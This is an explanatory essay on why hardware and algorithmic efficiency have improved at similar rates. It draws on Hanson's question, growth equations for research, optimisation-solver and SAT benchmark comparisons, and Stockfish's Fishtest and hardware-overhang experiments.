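# Why AI Hardware and Algorithms Improve Together: Cheaper Computing, Shared Human Inputs and the Effect of Automated Research

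## Why hardware and algorithms might improve together

A computer's capabilities depend on its hardware, meaning the chips and the machines around them, and on its algorithms, the step-by-step methods its software uses to solve problems. Chip makers improve hardware by getting more calculation per second and per dollar. Mathematicians, programmers and AI researchers improve algorithms by finding ways to reach the same result with less calculation. The two gains multiply, so a chip that is twice as fast, running a method that needs half the steps, finishes a job in a quarter of the time.

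In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why hardware and algorithms had improved at roughly the same rate. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper over four decades, a gain hardly any other useful product could match, and algorithms seemed to have kept within a factor of two of that rate. Hanson suspected a shared cause, even though the two were developed in quite different ways. Huge companies with large economies of scale and their own research departments made the chips, while algorithms came mostly from small groups that each specialized in one problem and watched and copied each other.

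The "factor of two" compares growth rates, not the size of the gains. Hanson quoted the example of the N-body problem, the simulation of many bodies that pull on one another. Over thirty years, hardware made these simulations about ten million times faster (10^7), and better algorithms made them another ten billion times faster (10^10). The second number is a thousand times larger, but growth compounds, so the exponents are the fair comparison. Algorithms grew 10/7, or about 1.4, times as fast as hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% of the gains from hardware in the fields she studied, and records for optimisation software show something similar.

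Outside such fields, progress in hardware and algorithms matches much less closely. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, where a family is the set of exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. It measured how far the number of steps had fallen since the first method in each family. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, far faster than any chip. On problems with a thousand items, 18% of families improved faster than hardware, rising to 43% at a billion items. The median family did so only at about a trillion items. Hardware also improved smoothly, while algorithms stood still for years and then jumped.

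So the coincidence holds for a group of heavily used, well-documented problems, possibly because those are the ones people kept records of. Any explanation must allow for the many fields where chips became vastly cheaper but the best algorithm stayed the same.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. People in AI count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Hardware progress means more calculation per dollar or per chip, so a company that buys twice as many chips of the same kind doubles its compute without any hardware progress. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For AI the term usually includes better training data, because researchers infer algorithmic progress from how well models perform for their compute and cannot easily separate the effect of methods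 from that of data. According to *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, better data may even account for the larger part of this progress.

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^24 FLOP and a successor two years later. In that time, chips double their calculations per dollar, the developer doubles its budget, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third. The successor's training run uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its effective compute, or training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is 12 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines the same quantity as the physical FLOP the developer would have needed if algorithms had not improved. Hardware accounts for a factor of two in the twelvefold rise, spending for another two and algorithms for three. In the AI literature, "compute growth"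 usually means the fourfold increase from hardware and spending together, so algorithms can improve as fast as compute grows while improving much faster than hardware.

### Possible causes

Hanson considered four explanations and was sceptical of three. The first is that hardware and algorithms are both digital technologies, which lend themselves to formal reasoning and perhaps grow faster as a result, but many digital technologies do not grow faster. The second is that better software tools might speed up both, since experts in both fields use software in their work, though accounts of either field seldom give tools much of the credit. The third is that better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible. This is plausible, since engineers design and simulate chips with software, but Hanson remarked that it was not the story he had heard.

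One possible explanation is that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on limited machines. Better machines would then let researchers try more ideas, some of which would beat the best existing method. This applies directly to AI, where researchers test a new idea by training models with it, so the compute available for experiments limits how many ideas they can test.

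*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is evidence against the strict claim that better algorithms always require more compute. It estimated how much compute went into developing each of a catalogue of AI innovations. Half of them would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. However, that half could account for only a small part of the progress if a few compute-intensive innovations brought most of the gain.

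A few days after the post, Hanson suggested another way hardware could affect algorithmic progress. People may already have known better algorithms whose large overhead made them useless on small machines. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem with n items and a new one takes 1,000 × n. The old method is faster below a thousand items, but at a million items the new one is a thousand times faster. A programmer whose machine can handle only a few hundred items has no use for the new method. When bigger machines arrive and everyone switches to it, the change looks like a burst of algorithmic progress. Sherry and Thompson found cases where the gain from better algorithms depended on problem size. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most like a given one, the gain was 15-fold for a hundred items and about four-million-fold for a hundred million.

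Methods for training AI models can behave the same way. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, calls an improvement "scale-dependent" if its advantage over earlier algorithms grows with the quantity of compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested the distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), using small language models of two sizes. The techniques they had classed as independent of compute together reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Those they had classed as compute-dependent performed worse than the standard method on the smaller models and matched it on the larger ones. This trend is consistent with scale dependence, but the experiment did not reach the sizes at which these techniques should overtake the standard method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which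 covers a much wider range of sizes, argues that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in language models.

Scale-dependence could make hardware and algorithms appear to improve at the same rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is a model's capability, T its training compute and A the quality of the known algorithms. If T is 10 and A is 1,000, capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and there is too little compute to use most of what researchers know. If compute doubles to 20 with no new ideas, capability rises to 400. An analyst who estimates algorithmic efficiency in the usual way, as capability divided by compute, would see it rise from 10 to 20 and conclude that algorithms had improved exactly as fast as compute. Real methods will not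 follow such a simple formula, but the example shows how equal rates could appear without equal effort.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they could see compute growing. If they had expected to have only small machines, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, and they might have found better ways to use small training runs instead. If so, the existence of many scale-dependent methods does not prove that progress needed scale.

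Finally, hardware and algorithms could improve together without either causing the other, if a common driver speeds or limits both. Both fields need trained researchers and money, and success in AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and staff. In both fields, ideas have to spread between people before anyone can build on them, and every new chip or method has an adoption lag, the time between its first demonstration and its ordinary use. An equation for research helps show which of these drivers could make two fields grow at the same rate.

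### From research effort to progress

Economists have one, from work by Charles Jones in 1995 on the sources of economic growth. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, it reads

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here A is the current level of efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. F is research effort, which may consist of people, experimental compute (the compute researchers use to test ideas) or both. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of that effort.

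The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is the effect of past progress on the next step. If φ is 1, a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If φ is below 1, each further percentage point takes more effort than the last, and if φ is above 1, each takes less. Cunningham and colleagues summarize earlier work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors and put φ well below 1.

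Now suppose efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives that rate:

g_A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

If g_A is constant, the right-hand side must be constant too. Growth in effort pushes it up at the rate λ · g_F. Growth in efficiency pulls it down at the rate (1 − φ) · g_A. The two must cancel, so

g_A = [λ / (1 − φ)] · g_F = r · g_F

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write β for 1 − φ, so r = λ/β. They point out that the crudest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

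If λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.6, then r = 0.8/0.4 = 2, so efficiency doubles every two years when research effort doubles every four. Efficiency grows steadily only if effort does too. If effort then stays constant, the next three doublings of efficiency take about 2.3, 3.0 and 4.0 years.

The long-run growth rate, r · g_F, does not depend on the constant θ. Suppose preprints or open code spread ideas faster and make every researcher twice as productive, which doubles θ. Progress speeds up at first, but the growth rate then drifts back to r · g_F, leaving efficiency permanently higher than it would otherwise have been. Similarly, if everyone adopts each method five years after its discovery, the whole curve shifts five years later but is just as steep. Common drivers such as communication and adoption can therefore explain a burst or a delay, but they cannot explain why two fields grow equally fast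 over many decades unless ideas keep travelling faster and faster.

A burst fades faster when effort grows faster. In the equation, the gap between the actual and the steady growth rate halves roughly every 0.7/(λ · g_F) years. If λ = 1, that is about seven or eight months when effort triples every year, as it has recently in AI, and about fourteen years when effort grows 5% a year. In the slower case, a historian could easily mistake the tail of an old burst for the field's normal growth rate.

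The algebra is hard to apply to real fields because, as Erdil and colleagues stress, nobody knows for certain what belongs in F. A count of programmers leaves out the growth in the computers they used for experiments, and so attributes the computers' contribution to the programmers. A narrow count, such as the people working on the leading chess programs, can grow far faster than a broad one that includes everybody working on game-playing software. In practice, it is often impossible to show that any measure of effort predicts progress better than assuming effort makes no difference (λ = 0). This makes it hard to separate the effects of hardware and researchers using statistics alone.

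### When one input can replace another

If F contains both researchers and experimental compute, it matters how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2 raises its compute per researcher by about 20%, while a company with σ = 0.5 raises it by about 5%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, and each limits the other when σ is below 1.

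The difference is small for small changes and very large for large ones. The table is based on the formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with equal weight on researchers and compute. Effort starts at 1, and compute increases while the number of researchers stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with twice the compute | Effort with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 |

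With σ at 0.5, effort cannot exceed 2 however much compute is added, because there are too few people to think of experiments worth running. The value of σ could be high because a careful researcher can replace compute with thought by designing fewer and smaller experiments. It could be low because someone eventually has to test an idea at close to full size, and thought can't replace that test. For Hanson's question, cheap hardware alone can keep algorithms improving if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can do so only while the number of researchers also grows.

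### What each explanation predicts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes, partly for simplicity, that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving compute growth also halves the rate of algorithmic progress. For algorithms to improve as fast as compute, r has to be near 1. The theory doesn't imply that it is, so this is an empirical question, and estimates of r for software are mixed.

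For AI, Cunningham and colleagues do arrive at a rough value of 1, by dividing a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by a threefold yearly growth in research effort. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they take both staff and experimental compute to be tripling each year, so the result would be the same whether progress came from researchers, compute or any mix of the two. Also, compute is growing because there are more chips as well as better ones. Algorithms that keep pace with compute are therefore improving faster than hardware, which is a different pattern from the one Hanson described.

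Algorithmic progress depends less on compute growth once researchers count as an input too. In the version of their model with σ = 1, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that labour carries about two thirds of the weight at OpenAI. If staff and compute have been growing at the same rate and only compute growth then halves, algorithmic progress slows by only a sixth. They add that staff and compute would probably slow together, since the same investment pays for both. That is realistic, but the slowdown would then not show which of them had mattered.

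Suppose instead that hardware and algorithms only draw on the same supply of scientists or funding. Each field's growth rate is then its r times the growth rate of its research effort. If effort rises 10% a year in both, and r is 4 for chips and 1 for algorithms, chips improve about 40% a year and algorithms about 10%. Equal rates therefore require more than a shared input. Effort growth and returns must both be similar across the two fields, or a difference in one must happen to offset a difference in the other. The common-driver explanation still depends on a coincidence, though perhaps a less surprising one if research of all kinds tends to have similar returns.

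Hanson made testable predictions from the idea that hardware progress is the key to algorithm progress. By 2013, serial hardware, which does one operation after another, was improving more slowly than before, but parallel hardware, which does many at once, had not slowed. He therefore expected serial algorithms to improve more slowly too, and parallel algorithms to keep their pace. He thought power limits would later push chip makers towards reversible computing, which avoids the heat a chip gives off when it erases information. Progress in parallel hardware would then slow as well, and progress in all algorithms would slow by a comparable amount. He also thought governments would do better to subsidise hardware research than algorithm research, because better algorithms would follow a little later anyway. On this view, self-improving algorithms were also less likely to make huge gains.

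The record for textbook problems fits the serial prediction badly. In a review of 118 problems, *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress on exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s, though single processors kept improving rapidly for about three more decades. Progress on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, long before parallel chips reached ordinary computers. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s. Hanson expected this shift, but it began too early for a slowdown in serial hardware to have caused it. Most of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Around half of these problems already have an algorithm that theory shows to be the best possible, up to a constant factor, which leaves no larger improvement to find.

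Sorting is a poor test of the idea that faster hardware improves algorithms by allowing more experiments, because researchers can prove on paper that a sorting method needs fewer steps, without running it. A better test would use a field where people find improvements by trying them on machines, ideally one where hardware changed while other factors stayed the same. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of projects from a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, suggests looking for applications whose hardware stayed constant for years and then improved suddenly, but warns that such cases are probably rare and hard to interpret. It also proposes writing modern programs for 1980s machines and running 1980s methods on modern ones. If modern methods do well on the old machines, then progress in the 1980s was limited by ideas or by the experiments needed to find them. If they do well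 only on new machines, the gain depended on better hardware.

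## Optimisation solvers: gains from code and gains from machines

An optimisation solver is a general program that takes a description of a planning or logic problem and returns the best answer, or proves that no answer exists. People improve solvers largely by trying out changes on computers. Companies have sold versions with known release dates since 1988, so researchers can run an old version on a new computer to see how much the computer alone contributes.

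The simplest of these problems is the linear program, where the goal is to find the best value of some quantity, such as a refinery's profit, within limits on simple sums, such as the total crude oil or plant hours used. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers, which is needed for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to open a warehouse. This requirement makes the problem far harder. A solver first ignores it and solves the remaining linear program. If the solution opens 0.4 of a warehouse, the solver splits the problem in two, one with the warehouse closed and one with it open, and repeats the process on each. This search can involve hundreds of thousands of subproblems, and most improvements are meant to reduce that number. Cutting planes, for example, are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions without losing any whole-number ones.

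A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula about true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. Older solvers guess a value, follow the consequences and back up when they reach a contradiction. Solvers since the late 1990s also record the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, so the search does not run into it again. Chip makers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, so better SAT algorithms help to produce better hardware.

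### Separating the two gains

Suppose a 2001 solver takes 1,000 minutes on a 2001 computer and 50 minutes on a 2020 computer, while a 2020 solver takes one minute on the 2020 computer. The hardware gain is 20-fold, from running the old solver on the new computer, and switching to the new solver on that computer adds an algorithmic gain of 50-fold, for a total of 1,000-fold. Running the new solver on the old computer tests whether the two gains are independent. If they are, it should take 20 minutes. If it takes much longer, the new solver relies on features of new computers, and part of the 50-fold gain is due to the hardware.

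Much of the early evidence came from records kept for other purposes. Grace estimated that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, in a survey covering SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. The estimate rests on fewer of these fields than its wording suggests. Hardware and software seemed to contribute about half each in Go and physics simulation, as in chess. In factoring, the record number grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computer time spent on records also rose about ten-thousand-fold, and she could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware. Mixed-integer solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. Machine learning had only accuracy scores, which do not convert easily into a speed-up.

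Measured progress in SAT solving depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Grace took 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, and found that the best solving time fell by 19% a year on average. It fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken under a second and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. She also had a list of problems that the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had picked to illustrate fast progress. The solving time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Both sets of figures may be accurate, but only the competition figures are a good guide to progress on ordinary SAT problems.

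Grace warned that the best-known algorithmic problems may be the ones with unusually fast progress, and that many of her estimates were therefore optimistic. She advised readers to consider the motives of whoever reported a figure. Her physics figures came from a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation. She also advised trusting competitions more than retrospective studies, and problems singled out early more than those chosen after the gains had appeared. She suspected that easily measured qualities improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work.

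### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The most famous figure in this literature fails her test. Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher, described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold gain, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. A panel of scientists advising the US president repeated the figure in 2010 as evidence that algorithms had improved faster than hardware, and Hanson quoted it when he posed his question. The gap is smaller in annual terms. Algorithms doubled in speed every year while processors gained about 58% a year, so algorithms grew about one and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

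Grace thought the example was very likely chosen for its large speed-up. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early version of their study of textbook algorithms, Sherry and Thompson objected that it is a single case and that nobody knows whether linear solvers resemble algorithms in general. A broader test showed that the example is not typical even of solvers.

### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

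Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best old solver on each problem with the best new one. The old solvers were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003, and the new ones were their successors and two newer products, Gurobi and COPT. This method measures progress across the whole field and reduces the effect of one company's good or bad decade. They ran both groups on the same eight-core desktop computer.

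The hardware comparison used the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. The modern machine was about 20 times faster on average, although the gain on individual problems ranged from about 15 to more than 45 times, and the average speedup halved when other programs kept the remaining cores busy. Better algorithms made solving linear programs about nine times faster and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster, so the total gains were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold. Over twenty years, hardware speed grew by about 16% a year, compared with 12% for linear programming algorithms and 22% for mixed-integer algorithms, so both algorithm rates were within a factor of two of the hardware rate.

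The 50-fold speed-up is an average over the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both groups could solve within a day. In the newest library of test problems, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 even with a day on the modern computer, while the new ones typically solved those in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues did not combine these failures into one number because the result depends heavily on how they are counted. Treating each failure as a solution found at a one-hour limit gave a speed-up of 37 on this library. For the same solvers, a 24-hour limit gave 335, and a 24-hour limit with a hundredfold penalty for failing gave 8,125. Even without such choices, the combined gain on nine sample problems ranged from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold.

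Similar choices probably explain why older estimates disagree so widely. For CPLEX between 1991 and 2007, Grace's source implies a doubling every year. Another comparison of the same first and last versions, cited by Koch and colleagues, found a 68-fold gain, or about 30% a year. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold gain from software alone between 1991 and 2015, or about 76% a year. Commercial interest may also have affected the estimates. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the chief executive of Gurobi designed and analysed the best-known benchmark and had a reason to show large gains. The same paper adds that the benchmark's time limit made the older solvers look better than they were, which lowers the estimated gain.

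Koch and colleagues' own figure is biased in both directions. It leaves out problems that only new solvers can solve, which understates progress. Developers had also tuned their products to these public libraries, which overstates it. The new solvers could use all eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the gain attributed to code comes from parallel hardware that old code could not use.

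Memory also makes gains from code and gains from machines hard to separate. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no existing solver could handle. The traditional simplex method did not suit it, and the alternative, a barrier method, needed about 256 GB of memory, which few machines had. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. About a decade later, modern code on a machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory took 16.5 hours. Much of that gain came from the barrier method, which people already knew but had not been able to run properly.

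### The SAT time leap

The Koch experiment could not test new code on an old machine, because commercial solvers no longer run on 32-bit computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested this combination in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran six solvers, three dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

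| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New code on the old computer solved 94 problems, compared with 80 for old code on the new computer. The two teams tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one of a team's solvers finished. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

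The table also shows how much the two gains depended on each other. The old solvers solved 27 more problems on the newer computer, and the new solvers solved 97 more. Some of this difference would arise even if the gains were independent, because the number of extra problems solved depends on how many were just out of reach. But individual solvers differed too much for that to be the whole explanation. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The winner of the 2019 SAT Race, a competition for solvers, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines.

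This fits the idea that better hardware can make better algorithms worth using. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Robert Bixby's history of linear programming from 1985 to 1995 also shows that more computing power let people implement more advanced algorithms. The SAT result has limits. Every run had only 512 MB of memory, so the hardware gain leaves out two decades of growth in memory. The problems came largely from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, when the older solvers were already out of date. Fichte and colleagues also excluded newer and larger problems that would not have fit in the old computer's memory.

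### After processors stopped speeding up

Hanson predicted that once progress in serial hardware slowed, progress in serial algorithms would slow too. Ordinary processors improved at floating-point arithmetic by about 59% a year from 1988 to 2004. Clock speeds then levelled off, and makers added cores instead. For code that runs on one core, Koch and colleagues' figure since 2001 is only 16% a year. Their review of earlier studies allows a rough comparison, and the last column below converts each gain into a yearly rate.

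| Problem type | Period | Speed-up from code | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1987–2001 | about 1,000 | 64% |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| Mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

At first sight this is just what Hanson expected. Solver progress slowed sharply, and by about as much as processors did.

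The timing gives weaker support to the idea that solver progress slowed because hardware progress did. Between 1997 and 2001, while processors were still speeding up quickly, the typical linear program gained only 2.3-fold from better code, or about 23% a year. Much of the slowdown in linear programming therefore came before the one in hardware, although the largest models still gained more than 20-fold in those years. The slowdown in mixed-integer programming fits the hardware timing better, but the figure for 2002–2012 is too low because it covers only CPLEX, and the older version hit the time limit on 732 of 2,928 problems. Taken together, the studies imply that progress sped up again after 2012. That is possible, but it is more likely that the figures are not comparable, since the studies also used different test problems.

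Another, simpler explanation for slowing progress is that developers had already found the easy improvements. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems, and that linear programming has seen little theoretical progress. A shortage of easy improvements would produce the same slowdown even if processors had kept improving.

Developers' work after the mid-2000s is harder to explain with hardware as the main driver. The best way to speed up a mixed-integer solver is to search fewer subproblems. The new solvers finished 25 of the 339 test problems without splitting them, while the old ones did this for two. Extra cores help mostly by searching more subproblems at once. Koch and colleagues therefore think that hardware and algorithms now reinforce each other less than they used to. Yet mixed-integer code still improved by 22% a year, faster than single-core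 hardware.

SAT solvers show no clear slowdown either. In the time leap test, the best of the old solvers, from 2003, finished 93 of the 200 problems on the 2019 computer. MiniSat, from 2008, finished 178, and the best solver of 2019 finished 195. Most of the gain came around the time processors levelled off, but solvers after 2008 had little room left to improve on this test. Grace's competition data show solving times falling by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. A change of computer in 2011 may explain a little of the acceleration, though probably not most of it.

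Hanson also expected parallel algorithms to keep improving at the same pace, since progress in parallel hardware had not slowed. As of 2020, no leading linear or mixed-integer solver used graphics processors, the most powerful parallel chips in wide use. These chips suit dense tables of numbers, while solver data consist mostly of zeros. Graphics processors have since contributed to progress in linear programming, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). So cheap parallel hardware led to new algorithms, but only after a decade or more.

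Steady commercial demand could explain solver progress without any help from hardware. Businesses have paid for linear programming software for decades, which funds specialists who keep improving it. Such specialists seem able to catch up quickly. Cardinal Operations launched COPT in 2019, Alibaba followed with MindOpt in 2020 and Huawei with OptVerse in 2021. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, some of the new products already rank among the top performers on standard benchmarks. That would be difficult if progress depended on secrets or unusual machines, but it fits a field where ideas circulate freely and the main cost is skilled labour.

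### Algorithms that nobody chose for their speed

Solvers are famous partly because they improved so much. Sherry and Thompson chose algorithms by a method that depended much less on past improvement. They used course lists from 20 leading universities to identify 11 areas of computer science. For each area, they took one well-known textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, and included the problems presented as important in those books. They then searched 1,137 research papers for improvements to these algorithms. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm that reduced the number of steps in the worst case.

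The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items, 15% at a million and 28% at a billion. Processors improved by roughly 30% a year over the same decades, so the median family improved at least half as fast as hardware only on problems of about a million items or more. Even there the median is misleading, because most families either barely improved or improved much faster than hardware.

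This study probably understates progress on the kind of problem that solvers handle. It counts only improvements in the worst case, where every known method for SAT or mixed-integer programming takes exponential time. Sherry and Thompson treat a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, since both remain impractical for large inputs. Under that rule the 50-fold gain in mixed-integer programming would count as nothing, although the problems companies solve are rarely the worst case. The study also leaves out approximate methods and parallel versions that do the same total work in less time. Some algorithm families that barely improved by this measure may therefore have become much faster in practice.

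Even for solvers, where algorithms and hardware did improve at similar rates, the match is looser than it sounds. Hardware made solvers about 20 times faster in the two decades after 2001. Algorithms improving at half that rate would have made them about 4.5 times faster, and algorithms improving at twice that rate about 400 times faster, yet both rates would count as within a factor of two of hardware's.

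## Chess engines: a field whose inputs can be counted

The solver studies measured how much algorithms improved, but not how much research the improvements took. The research behind chess engines is better documented. A chess engine is a program that picks a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the past decade, is open source, and its volunteer developers have kept public records of their tests since 2013.

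Playing strength also has a standard measure, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger player should take about 64% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. The Stockfish team warns that ratings from different groups of opponents are not comparable. Top engines also draw nearly every game from balanced openings, so the measured gap depends on whether testers start from lopsided positions. These problems shrink when the same engines meet under the same conditions. Many old engines still run on new computers, so an experimenter can vary the engine and the machine separately.

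### How a change gets into Stockfish

In early 2013 Gary Linscott created Fishtest, which tests changes to Stockfish on computers lent by volunteers. Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, explains the procedure.

A developer writes one idea, such as a new rule for abandoning unpromising moves, into a copy of the code. Fishtest sends the changed version and the current one to volunteers' machines, where the two play each other. Each side has ten seconds per game, plus a tenth of a second per move.

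As the results come in, Fishtest compares the hypothesis that the change adds nothing with the hypothesis that it adds a little strength, and calculates how much more probable the results are under the second. According to a forum thread, *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, the change passes when the logarithm of that ratio reaches 2.94, which means the results are 19 times as probable if the change helps. It fails at −2.94. These limits keep the chance of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a change to about 5% each. Tests of clearly good or bad changes finish quickly, while tests of marginal ones need many more games.

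A change that passes then goes through a second test with six times as much thinking time. If it passes again, the maintainers review the code, and they may reject it if it adds a lot of complexity for a small gain.

The gains are usually tiny. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) lists a change that needed 134,144 fast games to pass the first test. It won 489 more games than it lost, an advantage of slightly over one Elo point, and then failed the test with longer games. If a typical game runs to 60 moves and both sides use all their time, the first test took about 50 days on one processor core. A successful change in the contributors' guide needed 91,232 of the longer games, or about 200 core-days on the same assumptions. When the Stockfish team released version 16 in 2023, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of cores, enough to finish those games in half an hour if nothing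 else was running.

Compute helps chess engine developers find out which small ideas work. The number of games needed rises with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a half-point improvement takes about four times as many games as confirming a one-point improvement. With a tenth of the computers, the developers might have had the same ideas, but they would have had to guess whether most of them worked.

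Compute can also do some of the developer's work. Fishtest can automatically tune the numerical settings that determine much of an engine's behaviour. It plays short matches with a setting slightly raised and slightly lowered, moves the setting towards the winning value, and repeats. Statistical skill can also reduce the compute needed. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, analysing games in pairs rather than individually saves a substantial share of testing resources.

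### New engines on old machines

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how well a modern chess engine would have played on old computers. He imitated slower processors by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, from 2016, could examine. He estimated that it would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

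Hippke's rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used the speeds Stockfish had reached on old processors, which are a better guide than general speed ratings. It moved the estimated date to 1997, when an ordinary home computer running Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level. Home computers running the engines of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better algorithms were worth roughly a decade of hardware progress.

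The rerun also showed that the value of extra compute depends heavily on how much an engine already has. Hippke started at 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved that number. The first seven halvings lowered Stockfish 8's rating by a total of 325 Elo points, and the next five lowered it by another 1,074.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that some progress comes from better software, some from bigger computers, and some from software that suits bigger computers better. He proposed two matches to separate these effects. In one, the new engine runs on the old machine with less and less compute until it only just beats the old engine. In the other, the old engine runs on the new machine with more and more compute until it catches up with the new engine. If the new engine needs only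 1% of the old machine's compute, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute, software has improved 100-fold at the old task. The remaining factor of 100 in the 10,000-fold gain reflects adaptation to larger machines.

Adaptation probably matters in chess. Hippke thought that Stockfish's developers tune it to search a few million positions per move, because they test it in fast games on modern computers, and that nobody tunes it for a few thousand. His results may therefore understate what modern programmers could do with old machines, perhaps by a factor of a few. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network, did worse on slow machines. It needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating on a 1990s processor.

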